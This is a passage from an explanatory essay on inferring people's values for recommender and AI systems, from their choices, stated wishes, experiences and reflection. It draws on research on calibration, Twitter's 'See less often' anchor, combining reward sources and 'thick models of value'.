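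The method works only if the same line holds at both prices and the real sales cover a wide enough range of answers. When the researchers used only sales at 25 cents, with stated willingness to pay as the predictor, the estimated fall was 14.7 points, almost twice the true figure. Most people said they would pay 25 cents for nearly every snack, so the data contained little information about snacks that most people would refuse. In a revised version of the paper, Bernheim and colleagues allow the bias to differ between conditions such as high and low prices.

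They consider the method less suitable for complex decisions, such as buying a car, and don't recommend treating each person as a separate setting. A platform could use it to forecast how viewers in general would respond to a new kind of limit, but not to discover what one viewer wants. Calibration also treats real choices as correct. If an analyst calibrated viewers' wishes against their logs, the viewer's wish to watch for 30 minutes might become a prediction that she will watch for 90. That would be a good forecast, but it would discard the evidence that she wants to watch less.

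### Using a rare signal to interpret common ones

Platforms have many more clicks than explicit opinions. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) used one explicit signal to work out how much common signals such as clicks indicate about what users value. The explicit signal was the "See less often" button, which Twitter users could press on notifications they disliked. The researchers call this button an anchor because it links other behaviour to whether the user valued the notification, which can't be observed directly.

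In a simplified example of an anchor, users press the button on 10 per cent of the notifications they don't value and never on those they do. If they press it on 1 per cent of the notifications they reply to, about 10 per cent of those were unwanted, so they value about 90 per cent. If they press it on 4 per cent of the notifications they open, they value only about 60 per cent of those. The platform can then interpret a reply from someone who has never pressed the button.

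The researchers assumed that nobody presses the button on a notification she values. They also made three assumptions about how the button relates to other behaviour:

- Pressing it is informative about value, whatever else the user has done.
- Pressing it does not cause any of the other behaviour in the model.
- A press is equally strong evidence whether or not the user opened the notification first.

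They also assumed that users value half of all notifications. To estimate how often users open the notifications they value, they compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with those its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the algorithm's. They caution that this step is a heuristic, because an algorithm trained to get clicks may get more of them without providing more value.

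People often open a notification to find out whether they want it, and only then press the button. The table compares a model that ignores this with one that allows for it, a choice that heavily affected the results.

| Behaviour | Estimated chance of value, ignoring this | Estimated chance of value, allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking on the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watching a video | 25% | 77% |
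| Following a link | 32% | 84% |
| Replying | 57% | 93% |

Since the starting figure was 50 per cent, the simpler model treats watching a video as evidence that the user did not value the notification. The fuller model is more plausible, but the researchers judged it mainly by whether its results matched their expectations. Its 93 per cent for replies looks too high, given later evidence that people on X often reply to posts they dislike. Someone who writes an angry reply may never press the button, and the model would then count her reply as evidence of value. Milli and colleagues suggest further checks, such as whether the estimates predict survey answers and whether more users complain or leave once the platform optimises for those estimates.

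The designer's choice of anchor also determines what counts as value in the model. If the viewer's app used a "not interested" button as its anchor, it would learn which videos she rejects, but not when she would rather stop watching.

### Four rules for giving a source authority

A designer could trust people's choices unless there is evidence of a specific error, which is close to Bernheim and Rangel's criterion. The best argument for this rule is that people usually know more about their own lives than a designer does, so anyone who overrules them should be able to name the mistake. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, applies a simpler version, measuring the value of recommendations by the extra engagement they produce. The paper says higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare, but that its model focuses on choice. The rule fails for the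 addict in Parfit's example, who makes no factual error about the drug. A system that followed his choices would keep supplying him.

Another rule is to trust reflection, as ideal-adviser theories do. When someone thinks over her choices, answers and feelings, she can decide how much each should count, so the designer doesn't have to. But she can't reflect on what she has no way of knowing. A man may think for months before training as a surgeon, endorse the plan each time he reconsiders it, and find after ten years that he hates operating.

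Trusting experience avoids this problem because it relies on how the surgeon's days feel rather than how he expected them to feel. The strongest argument for it is that he has to live through those days, and a bad forecast or a persuasive adviser can't make a miserable day pleasant. The rule goes wrong when people care about something besides their feelings. A woman sitting with her dying father may rate every hour 2 out of 10, and a system that followed her ratings would suggest she do something more pleasant, even if being with him matters more to her.

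A more cautious rule is to keep every source and avoid actions that any of them strongly condemns. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) argues for keeping conflicting sources, using the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. The standard method multiplies the probabilities of the two pieces of evidence for each food she might want. Suppose a program assigns a 90 per cent probability to Alice asking for toast if she wants toast, and 1 per cent if she wants cake. It assigns her record of choosing cake a probability of 0.1 per cent if she wants toast, and 90 per cent if she wants cake. The products are 0.0009 for toast and 0.009 for cake, so the program calculates a 91 per cent probability that she wants cake. That figure may be so high only because the program made no allowance for moments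 of weakness.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead keep a range of goals open and let the system pause to ask before it does something irreversible. In their simulated kitchen, the system can turn dough into either cake or toast. When one source favours cake and the other toast, it should make the dough and then stop. Their main method usually did this, though it sometimes did nothing. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, following any goal in the method's combined range does no worse by the person's true goal than following the worse of the two original sources. This guarantee is of little use if both sources are bad. Jayamma's years at the kiln and her failure to ask for promotion both suggested that she should keep carrying bricks, so a system that used only those sources would detect no conflict and have no reason to ask.

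### What each rule would do for the viewer

| Rule | Evidence that decides | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Trust choices | Her 90 minutes, unless a specific error explains them | Plays videos for as long as she watches, and enforces a limit if she buys one |
| Trust reflection | Her 45 minutes | Stops after 45 minutes, and asks her to review the limit a month later |
| Trust experience | Her 3 out of 10 for the last half hour | Suggests stopping after an hour, if what she would do instead feels better |
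| Keep every source | All of her figures | Pauses after 45 minutes and asks whether she wants to continue, without locking her out |

A little more evidence could change some of these results. If turning off automatic play cut her viewing to 60 minutes, and she said she had not noticed the time, even the rule based on choices would give less weight to the last half hour. If she lies awake after switching off the videos and rates that time 2 out of 10, the rule based on experience would let the videos continue.

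The designer must also define what counts as doing nothing under the cautious rule. If the next video starts automatically, a system that never interrupts her still affects how long she watches. The designer also has to decide how strongly a source must count against an action to block it. If counting slightly against it is enough, her wish to watch for 30 minutes rules out watching for longer, and the 90 minutes she actually watches rule out watching for less, so no option is left.

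For evening videos, the cautious rule seems best, because asking takes little effort and she can change her answer the next day. If a system has to act and can't ask her, it should give the most weight to her considered judgment, since she reached it knowing how much she watches. This assumes the judgment passes the checks described earlier, such as whether she would reach the same figure with a different adviser.

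### Unfamiliar situations and richer models of value

The choice of rule matters less when the sources agree, as they often do in everyday life. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong points out that people who regret something tend to avoid it afterwards and to complain about it, so their choices, words and feelings match. He compares the sources to a barometer and a thermometer in a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms, where the two instruments would be interchangeable until the first rainstorm. Armstrong expects a powerful AI system to take people into situations far from familiar ones, where the methods of extracting values would give the most divergent results.

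Suppose a system could generate videos that fit the viewer's mood perfectly. She might watch until three in the morning and rate every minute 9 out of 10. A rule based on her experience, which used to end her evening early, might now let her keep watching. The 45 minutes she settled on would be little help, because she had ordinary videos in mind. Armstrong argues that nobody can tell when a method has failed without a theory of what it is meant to find, which would make it hard to use several methods with different weaknesses to correct one another.

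*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also objects that a preference ranking leaves out people's reasons, so it doesn't distinguish values from impulses. The paper argues that the usual corrections don't solve this. Someone has to decide which choices are suspect and what full information includes, and the ranking doesn't contain the answer. Rules that trust choices and rules that trust reflection therefore both need a standard from outside the data.

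Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without fixing which values people should hold. They describe four ways to do this:

- Limit values to considerations that are part of living well, and exclude mere means to something else, such as acquiring wealth.
- Require a link to real life, for example that the person came to the value by dealing with a moral situation.
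- Check that the value is beneficial from several perspectives and in several contexts.
- Require a new value to improve on an old one, for example by correcting an omission. Someone torn between honesty and tact might find that respect for the other person explains when each should come first.

Their main example is the moral graph described earlier, which is built by asking people whether someone became wiser by moving from one value to another. Such a model might record that the viewer watches videos to rest after work, and that she values rest because it gives her energy for her friends. A system with this record could ask her whether the perfect videos still leave her rested, a question that her 90 minutes alone would not suggest.

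The proposal makes it easier to apply what a person has said to a new situation, but it doesn't remove the need for judgment. Someone who cares about wealth for its own sake may object to a model that treats it only as a means. Even a viewer who accepts the model's account of her values may not be able to tell from it whether an hour of laughter is worth an hour of sleep. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations. A designer who tries one should therefore show the viewer what it has recorded about her reasons and let her correct it.
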